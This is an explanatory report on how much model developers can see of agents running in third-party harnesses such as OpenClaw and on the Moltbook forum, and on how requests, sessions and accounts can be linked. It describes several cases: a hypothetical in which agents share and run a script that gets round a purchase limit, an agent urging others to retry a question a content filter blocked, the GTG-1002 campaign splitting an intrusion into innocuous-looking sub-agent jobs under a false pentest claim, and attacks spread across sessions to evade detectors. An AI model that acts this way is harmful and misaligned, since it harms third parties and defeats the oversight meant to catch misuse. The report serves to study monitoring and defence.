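# What model developers can see of multi-agent activity in third-party harnesses

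## How third-party agents reach a model, and what OpenClaw and Moltbook are

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it take actions such as reading files, running commands, sending messages or booking a train. That program is called the harness. The model's developer is the company that trains the model and serves it to customers, for example Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Developers offer their own harnesses, including Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, but anyone with some programming skill can write one. Many agents run in a third-party harness, which the model's developer neither wrote nor hosts. An agent's owner is the person or firm that sets it up and pays for its use of the model.

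The model behind such an agent usually runs on the servers of its developer or a hosting company, while the harness, with the agent's files and tools, runs on a machine the owner controls. Most of what a developer can know about the agent comes from the traffic between the two. In early 2026, a great many people began running such agents with OpenClaw, a free harness, and the agents replied to one another publicly on a forum called Moltbook. An episode is a course of events that several agents, usually with different owners, produce together. It is unclear how much of an episode any developer can see.

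### The agent loop

Language models take in text (and often images) and return text. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." If an owner asks an agent for the cheapest train to Lyon on Friday, for example, the model can write a request for a train search, but another program has to run it.

1. The harness assembles a request, which is one call to the model. It contains the owner's message, the agent's standing instructions, and a list of tools with a description of each and of the inputs it takes.
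2. The model returns a tool call: a structured instruction naming one of the tools and filling in its inputs, for instance "fetch web page" and the address of a railway's timetable.
3. The harness carries out the call on the owner's machine.
4. The harness sends a new request with everything from the first one, plus the model's tool call, plus the result (here, the text of the timetable page).
5. The model returns another tool call, and steps 3 and 4 repeat, or it returns a final answer and the harness stops.

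OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same sequence, so a harness written for one developer's model needs fairly little work to run on another's. Because step 4 repeats the earlier conversation, each request in a long run contains the one before it, until the harness has to shorten the history to fit the model's limits. A session is the chain of requests from one run of one agent.

Step 3 happens out of the developer's sight. Anthropic receives the tool's description and the result that the harness sends back, but never the tool's code. If a tool named "save note" actually posts to a public website, the request contains only the name, the description and whatever result the harness reports. The exceptions are a few tools, including web search, web page fetching and code execution, that Anthropic runs on its own servers when a customer switches them on. Anthropic says, however, that the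 vast majority of tool traffic goes through tools that customers define and run.

### OpenClaw and persistent agents

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer who had earlier founded the software company PSPDFKit, began OpenClaw in November 2025. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a weekend project, a relay for WhatsApp messages that Steinberger built with Claude Code. The relay grew into a personal assistant called Clawdbot. According to Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?*, Anthropic thought the name was too close to "Claude" and asked for a change. The project became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw on 30 January. All the names refer to the same code, which anyone may download and alter. By February, more than 179,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had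 starred it. The project was still publishing releases in October 2026, when *v2026.10.1* came out.

OpenClaw's core program, the gateway, runs on the owner's machine and connects the model to the owner's messaging apps (WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Signal and about a dozen others) and to tools for browsing, running commands and handling files. The machine has to stay on. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* suggests a laptop for testing and an old desktop or a small rented server for continuous use. Weidener and colleagues note that all the data stays on that machine and that there is no central server between user and agent. So, unlike the operator of an ordinary chat service, nobody at the project holds the conversations of all its users.

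OpenClaw builds the prompt for each request from its own base text, the owner's context files and the agent's skills, according to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*. Plug-ins can add text to the prompt before OpenClaw sends it, and can block a tool call after the model returns it. The harness saves the transcript of the run locally. A model developer that receives the requests gets the assembled text and may have no reliable way to tell which part the owner typed and which part a plug-in added.

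Unlike a chatbot, agents like these persist across sessions. A model keeps nothing from one run to the next, so OpenClaw writes notes to memory files on the owner's disk and includes them in later requests. Another file, SOUL.md, describes the agent's personality. Together, these files let an agent resume work days later in a different session, and on a different model if necessary.

A skill is a bundle of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads and follows to extend what it can do (Willison, 2026, *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*). Owners share skills freely, and Weidener and colleagues found at least 5,705 in the project's public registry in early 2026. The model receives a skill as more text in its prompt, though the skill may come from a stranger whom neither the owner nor the developer has dealt with.

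The harness also has a heartbeat, a timed wake-up. At a set interval it sends the model a standard message telling it to read and follow a checklist file, HEARTBEAT.md. If nothing needs doing, the model replies with a fixed acknowledgement, which the harness discards. In the spring of 2026 the default interval in OpenClaw was 30 minutes, or an hour for owners who had signed in with an Anthropic subscription. At the 30-minute setting, an agent can wake 48 times a day without anyone typing anything. By default, each wake-up continues the agent's main session and includes its whole history, around 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). To save money, an owner can have each wake-up start a new session. The request then omits the earlier conversation and is between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens long.

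### Access routes

A harness's requests must eventually reach a computer that runs a model. OpenClaw's *Model Providers* lists more than thirty services and programs for this, and nearly all of them fit one of five access routes.

- With an API key, the owner opens an account with the developer and pays by use, and the developer receives each request directly, along with the key that identifies the account.
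- With a subscription login, the harness signs in on the owner's monthly plan for a product such as ChatGPT or Claude, and the developer again receives the request, this time under that subscriber's account.
- Through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, the cloud company receives the request, and how much the developer learns of it depends on the arrangement between the two firms.
- Through a router such as OpenRouter, which passes requests on to models from many developers, the router receives the request first, and the developer usually sees the router as its customer.
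- On the owner's own hardware, with an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), no outside company receives the request at all.

Some cases don't fit neatly into these categories. Together AI rents out open-weight models that other firms trained, so requests go to Together AI and not to the firm that trained the model. Google runs a cloud platform and also develops Gemini. The subscription route has been contentious, and OpenClaw's maintainers tell owners to check Anthropic's terms before using a community tool that relies on it.

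Switching an agent from one route to another takes a change of settings, and its memory files stay in place. One Moltbook agent, named Pith, wrote a long post about moving to Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* likened the move to a soul being ported to a different brain. It was still Pith to the other agents on the forum, and the developer of its old model would have noticed, at most, that some requests stopped.

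### Moltbook

The technologist Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026. Weidener and colleagues and *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI’s latest Pandora’s box* (Lichtenberg, 2026) both give this date. The site looks and works much like Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote in topic forums ("submolts"), and humans may only read. Schlicht told the New York Times that he wanted to give his own agent a purpose beyond to-do lists and email, so he had it create a social network for bots. He has also said that the agent built the whole platform with no code written by a human. Meta now owns the site.

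An agent joins Moltbook by loading a skill. Its owner sends it a link to a file on Moltbook's site and tells it to follow the instructions there. The agent copies several instruction files into its skills folder, registers an account, and gives its owner a link to claim the account by posting on X. The skill also has the agent add an instruction to its heartbeat checklist to fetch and follow another file from moltbook.com if four hours have passed since its last visit. Willison pointed out that whoever controls that file, including anyone who breaks into the site, can give new instructions to every agent that follows the schedule. How many agents follow it is less certain, since one early analysis that Weidener and colleagues review found no reliable four-hour rhythm in the posts.

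To post on Moltbook, a model returns a tool call containing the text, and the harness sends that text from the owner's machine to Moltbook's servers. When the model reads a thread, the harness fetches it and includes it in the next request as a tool result. A conversation between two agents therefore passes through two harnesses and a forum, and a developer has only the parts that its own model read or wrote.

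The forum's size is hard to state. Its home page showed 32,912 agents when Willison wrote about it on 30 January, and more than 1.6 million by 5 February, according to *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026). Researchers at the security company Wiz got into the database and found only about 17,000 human owners behind the agents, which is a better guide to how many people took part. One of the researchers, Gal Nagli, said he had told his agent to register a million accounts.

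Not every post was an agent's own idea. Astral Codex Ten supposes that some owners told their agents to post whatever they liked, while others gave a topic or dictated the words. People could also pose as bots and write posts themselves. Readers of the site cannot tell these cases apart, but a developer that received the request behind a post might, because the request would normally include any text the owner dictated.

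### Receiving, recognising and acting

In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Chen each run an agent in OpenClaw with an API key. Ana's agent uses Claude, Ben's uses an OpenAI model and Chen's uses Gemini. Ana wants four concert tickets, but the shop limits each customer to two. On its next visit to a forum for agents, her agent posts a question about the limit. When Ben's agent next runs, it reads the question and replies that a second account with a different email address gets around the limit. Chen's agent reads both posts, writes a script that opens dozens of such accounts, and posts it in the thread. By evening, Ana's agent and the agents of forty strangers have run the script.

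Each of the three developers received some of the data. Google received the two earlier posts, because Chen's agent had to read them, and Google's model wrote the script. OpenAI received the question and its model wrote the answer, but if Ben's agent never went back to the thread, OpenAI never received the script. Anthropic received Ana's original wish and, once her agent returned to the forum, the whole thread. None of the three has a log showing which models wrote the other posts or whose agents posted them. If Chen had run an open-weight model at home, no developer would have received the request that produced the script.

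It is a separate question whether an automated system that scans requests, an analyst, or a staff member who happens to read the forum recognised the pattern. Ben's agent made a remark about email addresses, and Chen's wrote web automation that might pass for a software test, so the problem is apparent only when the steps are read in sequence. Someone at OpenAI could read the entire sequence on the public site without any logs, but would then have to work out which of the posters, if any, was an OpenAI customer.

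Google might act by suspending Chen's account, but the script would stay on the forum and Ana's agent would keep running it. A developer might also see exactly what was happening and decide that evading a ticket limit did not justify a ban. A developer can also act without seeing the wider pattern. Willison highlighted a Moltbook post by an agent that could not produce an intact explanation of the PlayStation 2's disc protection, which he attributed to Anthropic's content filter. If he was right, the filter stopped a single reply, and the agent then suggested on the forum that others try the same question.

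If a developer bans nobody and publishes nothing about an episode, outsiders can't tell whether it never received the requests, logged them but never read them, or read them and took no action. More data would help with the first failure but do little for the other two.

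## What a single request shows, and why requests are hard to join into sessions

In the ticket example, Anthropic received every request from Ana's agent. What it could learn from them depends on how much each request contains and whether it can tell which requests came from the same run.

### The contents of a request

An agent's request consists mainly of the system prompt (its standing instructions), the earlier conversation, the tool definitions, and the results of any tool calls the harness has run.

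The developer also has the time of the request, the account that sent it and the model's reply. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company hosting a model observes only what crosses its interface. The company therefore does not see any program that edits text before it reaches the model. If an owner's software paraphrases forum posts before the model reads them, the developer's log will contain the paraphrase.

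Because the harness runs the tools, a request shows only what the harness reported and can't prove that an action took place. It also doesn't show what a person did afterwards, such as reading the agent's draft email and deleting it. Other agents' actions are missing too, except where this agent read about them.

Suppose Ana's agent wakes on its timer and visits the forum. The visit might take five requests.

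| Request | New text that Anthropic receives | What the model returns | What Anthropic does not receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System prompt, tool definitions, memory notes and the standard wake-up message | A call to read the checklist file | Whether Ana is at her computer |
| 2 | The checklist, which includes a visit to the forum every four hours | A call to fetch the latest posts | The code of the tool that fetches them |
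| 3 | Twenty posts by other agents | A call to post a question about the ticket limit | Which models wrote the twenty posts, and for whom |
| 4 | A message that the post succeeded | A call to save a note about the question | Whether the post is really on the forum |
| 5 | A message that the harness saved the note | The fixed acknowledgement that ends the run | Everything until the next wake-up, including the answer from Ben's agent |

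Because each request repeats the ones before it, request 5 alone contains nearly the whole visit. With OpenClaw's default settings, all five requests also include Ana's original message about wanting four tickets. If she has set wake-ups to start a new session, that message is missing, and Anthropic can see what she wanted only if the agent wrote it in its memory notes.

### Anthropic's study of tool calls

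In February 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API, the interface that customers' own software calls. It also used data from Claude Code, where the researchers could follow complete sessions. For the API, they had "no reliable way" to associate independent requests with sessions of agent activity, so they analysed each tool call separately.

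The researchers had Claude read each call together with the system prompt and the conversation up to that point, then score it from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant no consequences if the action went wrong, and 10 meant it could cause substantial harm. Low autonomy meant the agent seemed to be following explicit human instructions, and high autonomy meant it seemed to be operating independently. The researchers then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores. They treat the scores as a way to compare actions with one another, because Claude used general judgment rather than fixed criteria for each level.

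Most calls were low in risk, and software engineering accounted for almost half of them. The clusters at the extremes were more varied:

| Cluster of tool calls | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building backdoors that steal API keys, disguised as ordinary features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Making cryptocurrency trades for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
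| Monitoring system health and status during heartbeat checks | 1.1 | 8.0 |

The heartbeat cluster is the closest of these to Ana's agent. Nobody types anything before a heartbeat check, which would explain the high autonomy score, and a routine check can do little damage. But "heartbeat" is an ordinary word for automatic checks on servers, so the cluster may not contain OpenClaw agents. Even if it does, the scores are little help in judging a whole episode, because each one covers a single call. Reading a checklist, fetching posts, asking a question and saving a note would probably each get a low risk score. In the ticket example, the harm comes from forty strangers' agents running Chen's script, and no call by Ana's agent during this visit shows that.

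According to Anthropic, 80% of the sampled calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer, but in a sample of this size that is still about 8,000 calls.

The 73% figure for human involvement is an upper bound on what Claude should have found in the requests. The researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that it was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported a human where there was none. Many requests contain text from people who aren't steering the agent, such as a customer's message that the agent is moderating. An agent that reads a public forum could plausibly trigger the same mistake. The figure is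 a weaker guide to how many agents really had someone watching them, because a person may also review an agent's work after it leaves the API, where Anthropic can't see it.

The share of calls with human involvement also fell as tasks got harder, from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Long tasks are over-represented in all these figures because the researchers sampled calls rather than agents. An agent that edited the same file two hundred times had two hundred chances to enter the sample. Ana's agent had four chances on this visit, since its last request returned no tool call.

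The researchers couldn't tell whether the financial trades were real, because a harness connected to a live exchange and one connected to a simulator can both offer the model a tool called "place order" and return the same confirmation. Unless something else in the request reveals the simulation, the developer receives identical text in both cases. Anthropic believed that many of the apparent data thefts were evaluations, in which someone tests how a model behaves, but had no outside record to check this against.

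To protect privacy, the analysis system excludes any cluster with too few distinct tool calls or too few customers, so a task that only a few customers give to Claude never appears in the findings. This is reasonable for a study of general use, but it means the study could not have found a small coordinated episode, even if the sample had included every request from that episode.

The researchers could measure things in Claude Code that they could not measure through the API. One was how long Claude worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. As users gained experience, they more often let Claude act without step-by-step approval, from roughly 20% of sessions among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions.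 Interruptions also rose, from 5% of Claude's stretches of work among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. These measurements require knowing where a run starts and stops and which earlier runs belong to the same person.

### How far requests can be joined

Someone with requests 3 and 4 from Ana's visit could tell that they probably came from the same run, because request 4 opens with the entire text of request 3, including twenty forum posts. Anthropic's statement is therefore too strong if read literally, since it would mean that the two requests could not be linked.

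*SMetric* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used this repetition to rebuild sessions from real traffic. The paper studies how to spread agents' requests efficiently over many computers at Bailian, Alibaba's model-hosting platform. Its data covers two hours of requests to a commercial coding product on 29 May 2026. The requests carried no session identifier. For privacy, the data contained hashes in place of readable prompts, with one hash for every 512 tokens. A hash is a short code that is always the same for the same text.

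Their rule links request B to an earlier request A if three things are true:

1. A and B come from the same user.
2. B is one turn further into its conversation than A, going by the number of earlier messages.
3. B's series of hashes begins with all of A's.

Applying the rule repeatedly links requests into chains, and each chain counts as a session. The rule would put the five requests from Ana's visit in order without anyone reading them.

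Wang and colleagues give no error rate for the method, and it has obvious weak points. A "user" in their data may be one person or a whole organisation. If a company runs a thousand copies of an agent through one account, many runs will begin with the same long system prompt, and two short conversations might be hard to tell apart. The sessions they found averaged 2.3 turns, compared with 33 in a public set of coding-agent sessions they also tested. The coding work in the two datasets may differ that much, but sessions that ran past the two-hour window, or that the rule split by mistake, could also account for part of the gap.

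Companies that host models already compare the beginnings of requests to save computation. Their servers keep the intermediate results for recently processed text and reuse them when a new request starts the same way. In the Bailian data, more than 80% of this work was reusable. Around two thirds of the reuse came from earlier turns of the same session, and about 90% of it happened within roughly 100 seconds. However, the stored results are temporary and were not designed for investigations. Wang and colleagues also consider it impractical to match every incoming request against a record of past ones while the system is running, since the record would grow with the number of active sessions. They built their session chains afterwards from saved data.

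A developer can often join requests into sessions afterwards, and can often see a long run from one late request. Both depend on the harness resending the full history, which several common designs don't do.

When a conversation gets too long for the model, the harness usually asks the model for a summary and continues from that. The next request no longer begins with the old text, so matching by hashes fails. An analyst who can read the text might still link the requests, because the summary appears in both the model's response and the next request. Details left out of the summary appear only in the earlier requests.

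An agent can start sub-agents, each with its own instructions and conversation. Some begin with a copy of the parent's history, and Wang and colleagues found that these copies account for much of the overlap between sessions. Others begin with a short brief. If a parent asks one sub-agent to find a shop's purchase limit and another to write a form-filling script, the requests from one may not mention the other's task. The parent receives their results but may not receive the steps they took.

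If an owner has an agent start a new session at each wake-up, a day's activity becomes dozens of separate runs that share a system prompt and perhaps some memory notes. A note such as "asked the forum about the ticket limit" can help an analyst, but the agent writes these notes itself and may leave out anything it did not think worth saving.

A single request also shows only what came before it. Request 3 contains everything that led Ana's agent to post its question, but nothing that happened as a result. This is why Anthropic could give Claude the full history for each sampled call and still be unable to say how individual actions combined into longer sequences. The researchers had no reliable way to tell whether two sampled calls came from the same agent's work on the same afternoon.

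Anthropic's phrase "no reliable way" fits this evidence if it means that requests can sometimes be joined into sessions, but not dependably. A rule that works for simple agents and fails at an unknown rate for complicated ones is a poor basis for statistics about thousands of customers, whose harnesses Anthropic has never inspected. The same rule could be good enough for reconstructing what one account did on one evening.

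### Sessions that come with a label

This guesswork is unnecessary when the harness labels its requests, as Claude Code does. Anthropic's documentation describes a header, a line of data sent alongside the request, that contains a unique identifier for the current session. A company that passes Claude Code's traffic through its own server can use this identifier to group requests without reading their contents. NVIDIA's *Session IDs*, in the manual for its model-serving software Dynamo, lists further Claude Code headers that mark requests from child agents and from the children of those agents. A developer can use these headers to reassemble a run even when its sub-agents share no text.

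This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues, who name Claude Code and OpenClaw among the frameworks that send requests to Bailian and state that requests carry no session identifier. The most likely explanation is that the interfaces don't require one. A harness may add its own, but a host has to know where to look for it. LLM Gateway, a service that forwards requests to several developers, looks for Claude Code's session identifier inside a field meant for the user's ID. If it finds no identifier in any of the places it checks, it treats the request as belonging to no session. *KAIROS* (2026), another paper on serving agents efficiently, also starts from the problem that requests arrive independently and without agent identifiers.

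Wang and colleagues note that some interfaces, including one from OpenAI, have an optional mode in which the developer stores the earlier messages and the harness sends only what is new. In this mode, the developer must know which conversation each request continues. Customers cannot use it if their contracts forbid the developer to retain their data.

A developer that hosts the whole agent has an even fuller record. Anthropic's engineers describe a session log for agents that the company hosts, stored outside the harness so that a new harness can fetch it by its identifier and continue after a crash. In Anthropic's *Multiagent sessions*, several hosted agents work inside one session, and each has a thread with its own history. If three of these agents divided up the ticket job, Anthropic would have all three threads in one session, whereas it would have only some unlabelled requests if three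 OpenClaw agents did the job on their owners' laptops.

Labelled records of third-party runs exist on the owners' machines. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026) presents a background program that reads the transcript files coding agents leave on disk, where each entry has a time, a token count and a marker for the session boundary. Over 93 days, the program collected 51 sessions and 6,775 requests from Claude Code, Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and OpenClaw. These files can record the wrong model. In a test of 60 requests, the transcript listed Claude Sonnet 4.6 for every request, but an intermediate server had sent them all to a model from the Chinese company MiniMax.

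Anthropic's later research has been limited to its own harness. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people. The researchers could check Claude's classification of a session against telemetry, the usage data that the harness records automatically. More than 90% of the sessions that Claude labelled as writing or changing code did show code changes. Anthropic has no such telemetry for a third-party harness. The study leaves out sessions without a person taking part, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity, and the researchers could not measure whether anyone later used the code. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a method for joining third-party API requests into sessions since the February study.

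### What an investigator could do that the study could not

The February study describes what a research team could learn under strict privacy rules, not everything Anthropic's safety staff can find out. The researchers could not inspect the underlying data by hand. They worked from a random sample and reported only clusters that passed the minimum size. An investigator with grounds to suspect a particular account can take all of that account's traffic, sort it by time, and read it, provided the company has kept the requests and its rules permit access.

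The main difficulty is finding an agent's requests in the developer's logs. Chocron and colleagues propose that someone with authority to investigate, such as a platform's abuse team, place a distinctive string in material the agent is about to read, like a reference number in a support message. The harness passes the string to the model as part of a tool result, and the developer searches its logs for that string within a narrow period to find the account. In their tests this worked almost perfectly as long as the agent's owner was not trying to evade it. Their design assumes that the log already records a session identifier for every call, which is doubtful for many third-party harnesses, but one matching request would be enough to identify the account. Linking that account to others under the same control is a separate problem.

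Known investigations don't settle how well developers can join requests from third-party agents into sessions. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) reports that an agent did 80–90% of the work of an intrusion in that campaign, spread over many sessions and sub-agents. Anthropic evidently managed to link this activity, but the attackers were using Claude Code, the one harness whose sessions Anthropic can follow from end to end.

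Joining requests does not guarantee that anyone will recognise what they do together. Azarafrooz tested this with simulated attacks spread over several sessions. In a typical attack, the first session lists some files, the next reads a configuration file, a later one summarises the passwords in it, and the last sends a "report" to an outside address. One detector, a Claude model, judged each session separately. Another received every message from every session, in order, in a single prompt. When the wording was softened so that no session looked suspicious on its own, each detector caught only about half the share of attacks it had caught before. The second detector had all the evidence, and the complete log was well within the length the model could read.

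A third detector passed only the 50 most suspicious fragments to the same model, and its results held up on both versions. Azarafrooz proposed this detector himself, and the test was limited, with 54 scenarios in each version, models from one developer and prompts he had not tried to improve. The result for the full log is still a reason not to assume that a session identifier on every OpenClaw request would have been enough, because a person or program would still have had to notice that four ordinary-looking sessions were parts of the same theft.

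## Accounts, client identification and links between accounts

Every request that reaches a developer comes from some account, because somebody has to pay for it. Much enforcement happens at the account level. To study how people misuse Claude for hacking, Anthropic summarised the activity of each of 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It had found these accounts through automated safeguards and investigations by its Threat Intelligence team.

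An account is only a billing arrangement. It may belong to one person, to a company with thousands of customers, or to a group that controls several hundred accounts.

### What a developer knows about a customer

| Access route | What the developer usually has | What it often lacks |
|---|---|---|
| API key | The account, payment details and the network address of each request | The identities of people who use the customer's product |
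| Subscription login | The subscriber's login, payment details and network address | Any other accounts the subscriber holds |
| Cloud platform | Depends on the arrangement with the cloud company | The customer's login and payment details |
| Router | The router's own account | The router's customers, unless the router identifies them |
| Owner's hardware | Nothing | Everything |

A network address identifies an internet connection, so it is limited evidence of who sent a request. An agent on a laptop sends requests from its owner's home connection, while an agent on a rented server sends them from the hosting company's network, which also carries other customers' traffic.

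Cloud arrangements differ even within one company. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes its Claude Platform on AWS as the native Anthropic platform with AWS billing and authentication. On Amazon Bedrock, customers can tag requests with details such as a team name. AWS records these tags in the customer's own logs, but only if the customer has turned logging on. The tags help a business sort its own traffic and seem to have little to do with detecting misuse.

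A login and a payment card don't prove who somebody is. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company has started asking some users for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic is introducing the checks for "a few use cases", so most people who run OpenClaw on Claude have probably never been checked.

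Genuine account details can identify someone other than the person using the account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes criminals who stole a company's AI API keys from its software vendors. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. That key's account details would have led an investigator to a victim of the theft.

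### End-user identifiers

A company that rents out OpenClaw agents to 5,000 people might pay for all their model use through one API account. The model developer would then have one customer, the company. If three of the 5,000 used their agents for fraud, their requests would be mixed in with everyone else's, and banning the account would also cut off the other 4,997. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer optional fields that let a business indicate which of its users a request is for.

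OpenAI's field is `safety_identifier`, which *Safety best practices* describes as a string that uniquely identifies each user. The business should create it by hashing a username or email address, so that OpenAI never receives the original. For visitors who haven't logged in, it can send a session ID. The field replaces an older one called `user`, according to *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*. OpenAI also advises businesses to make people register and notes that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further, but it leaves businesses to do this themselves.

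The field matters most when OpenAI detects a violation. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, if an organisation's GPT-5 requests repeatedly reach high risk levels, the organisation first gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model. When an organisation sends identifiers, OpenAI can block the individual user. OpenAI can't currently reverse such a block, and it relies on the organisation to stop the person from opening a new account.

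OpenAI recommends the identifiers but doesn't require them. It also warns that they "do not carry over between APIs or sessions", so a business has to keep sending the same value. Two businesses that serve the same person may well send different values for her, since OpenAI doesn't specify a hashing method and one business might hash her email address while the other hashes her username. The identifier can therefore help OpenAI find a user within one business, but it is a poor way to track her across businesses.

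Anthropic's equivalent is `user_id`, inside the `metadata` field. Anthropic's *Create a Message* defines it as "An external identifier for the user who is associated with the request" and tells customers to leave out names, email addresses and phone numbers. It adds that "Anthropic may use this id to help detect abuse." LLM Gateway appears to look for Claude Code's session identifier in this field. If so, `user_id` doesn't always identify a user.

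Anthropic is also testing a fuller system. With Anthropic's *Create User Profile*, a business registers each of its customers and receives an ID for each, which it can send in a header named `anthropic-user-profile-id`. A profile has the type `application` if it represents an individual user of the business's product, or `passthrough` if it represents a company to which the business resells Claude. The business can add a country, the date the customer joined, and hashes of the customer's name and email address. Anthropic does not verify these details, according to its *User Profiles*.

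Anthropic sometimes has information about a customer beyond what the business reports. A business can send a customer to Anthropic's Verification Portal. It can also ask Anthropic to bill the customer directly, which Anthropic allows only if the customer has linked an Anthropic organisation to the profile and agreed to the billing. Some routers have a similar optional field. Vercel's *Safety identifiers* shows how customers of its AI Gateway can attach an identifier for an end user.

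None of these fields would help in Ana's case, because she is both the customer and the only user of her account. They also don't link several accounts held by one person. If Ana opened a second account with a different card and email address, neither `safety_identifier` nor `user_id` would connect it to the first.

### Recognising a harness

A developer can often tell which program sent a request. OpenClaw's requests contain its base text, standard wake-up message and tool descriptions, and a program may also name itself in a request's technical headers. Timing can help too, since requests triggered by a timer arrive more regularly than those typed by a person. Owners can alter the code, so a match on these features makes it likely, but not certain, that a request came from OpenClaw.

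Anthropic can also recognise its own harness because it knows what Claude Code normally sends, including session labels and usage data. In January 2026, it began blocking third-party harnesses that posed as Claude Code. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, wrote on X that the company had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness", according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses*. He acknowledged that the change had also caused some accounts to be mistakenly banned for triggering automatic abuse filters, and said Anthropic was reversing those bans.

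Those bans show a practical problem caused by missing telemetry. When a third-party harness produces odd traffic, Anthropic has only the requests to judge whether the account owner is abusing the service or the harness has a bug.

Anthropic can also change what Claude Code reports. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) describes a marker that an independent researcher found in Claude Code's system prompt. The marker recorded the user's time zone and whether the connection ran through a proxy, a server that relays traffic. it-daily reports that Shihipar called it an experiment from March 2026, aimed at unauthorised resellers and companies copying Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not have added such a marker to OpenClaw, because it doesn't control OpenClaw's code.

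A developer that recognises the harness learns what software an account uses, but very little about what several agents are doing together. Ana's requests would look like OpenClaw requests even before anyone mentioned tickets on the forum, and so would requests from an owner whose agent only sorts invoices. If Chen had written his own harness, his agent could have posted the same script in the same thread, and a search for OpenClaw accounts would have missed his account.

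The label can still narrow a search. An analyst who knows that an episode began on a forum for OpenClaw agents can start with the accounts that use OpenClaw, although there may be tens of thousands of them.

### GTG-1002: one actor and many sessions

Developers have connected large amounts of scattered activity when a single actor was behind it. The best-known case is the espionage campaign that Azarafrooz cited, which Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes in full. Anthropic calls the group behind it GTG-1002 and considers it sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

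The attackers built a framework around Claude Code and connected it to ordinary security-testing tools.

1. A human operator entered a target.
2. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them.
3. The operator reviewed the findings and approved the break-in.
4. Claude collected passwords and tested where they worked, and the operator authorised their use to get further into the network.
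5. Claude searched the stolen data for anything valuable, and the operator decided what to take.

In one example, getting from the first scan to a foothold in the target's systems took one to four hours of Claude's work and two to ten minutes of the operator's. Anthropic based its 80–90% figure for the AI's share of the work on the operation's pace, request volume and activity patterns.

The framework divided each attack into small jobs for separate Claude sub-agents. Each job appeared legitimate in isolation, so reviewing them one at a time would not have exposed the campaign. The operators also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. According to Anthropic, the attack was eventually detected because the activity was sustained. At the peak of the attack, the group made thousands of requests, at a rate of several operations per second. Far more data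 went into Claude than text came out, which suggested that Claude was sifting through stolen files rather than writing explanations for a human reader.

These signs become visible only over a longer stretch of traffic. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025, then spent ten days working out its extent and banning accounts as it identified them. Its investigators used Claude to analyse the enormous amount of data involved. By the time they finished, some of the intrusions had succeeded.

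The report doesn't give the number of accounts or explain how Anthropic connected them, so it is better evidence that a developer can link sessions than that it can link accounts. Anthropic also says it could see only the group's use of Claude. After the campaign, it began developing new techniques for investigating "large-scale distributed cyber operations", which suggests that it found its existing techniques inadequate.

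### Account networks that copied Claude's outputs

A later case shows much more about linking accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of distilling Claude in breach of its terms. Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, which developers routinely do with their own models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude across about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

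| Developer accused | Exchanges | Evidence Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, signs of common infrastructure, and timing that fitted MiniMax's public product plans |

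Anthropic also compared network addresses across the accounts. In some cases, other companies confirmed that they had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

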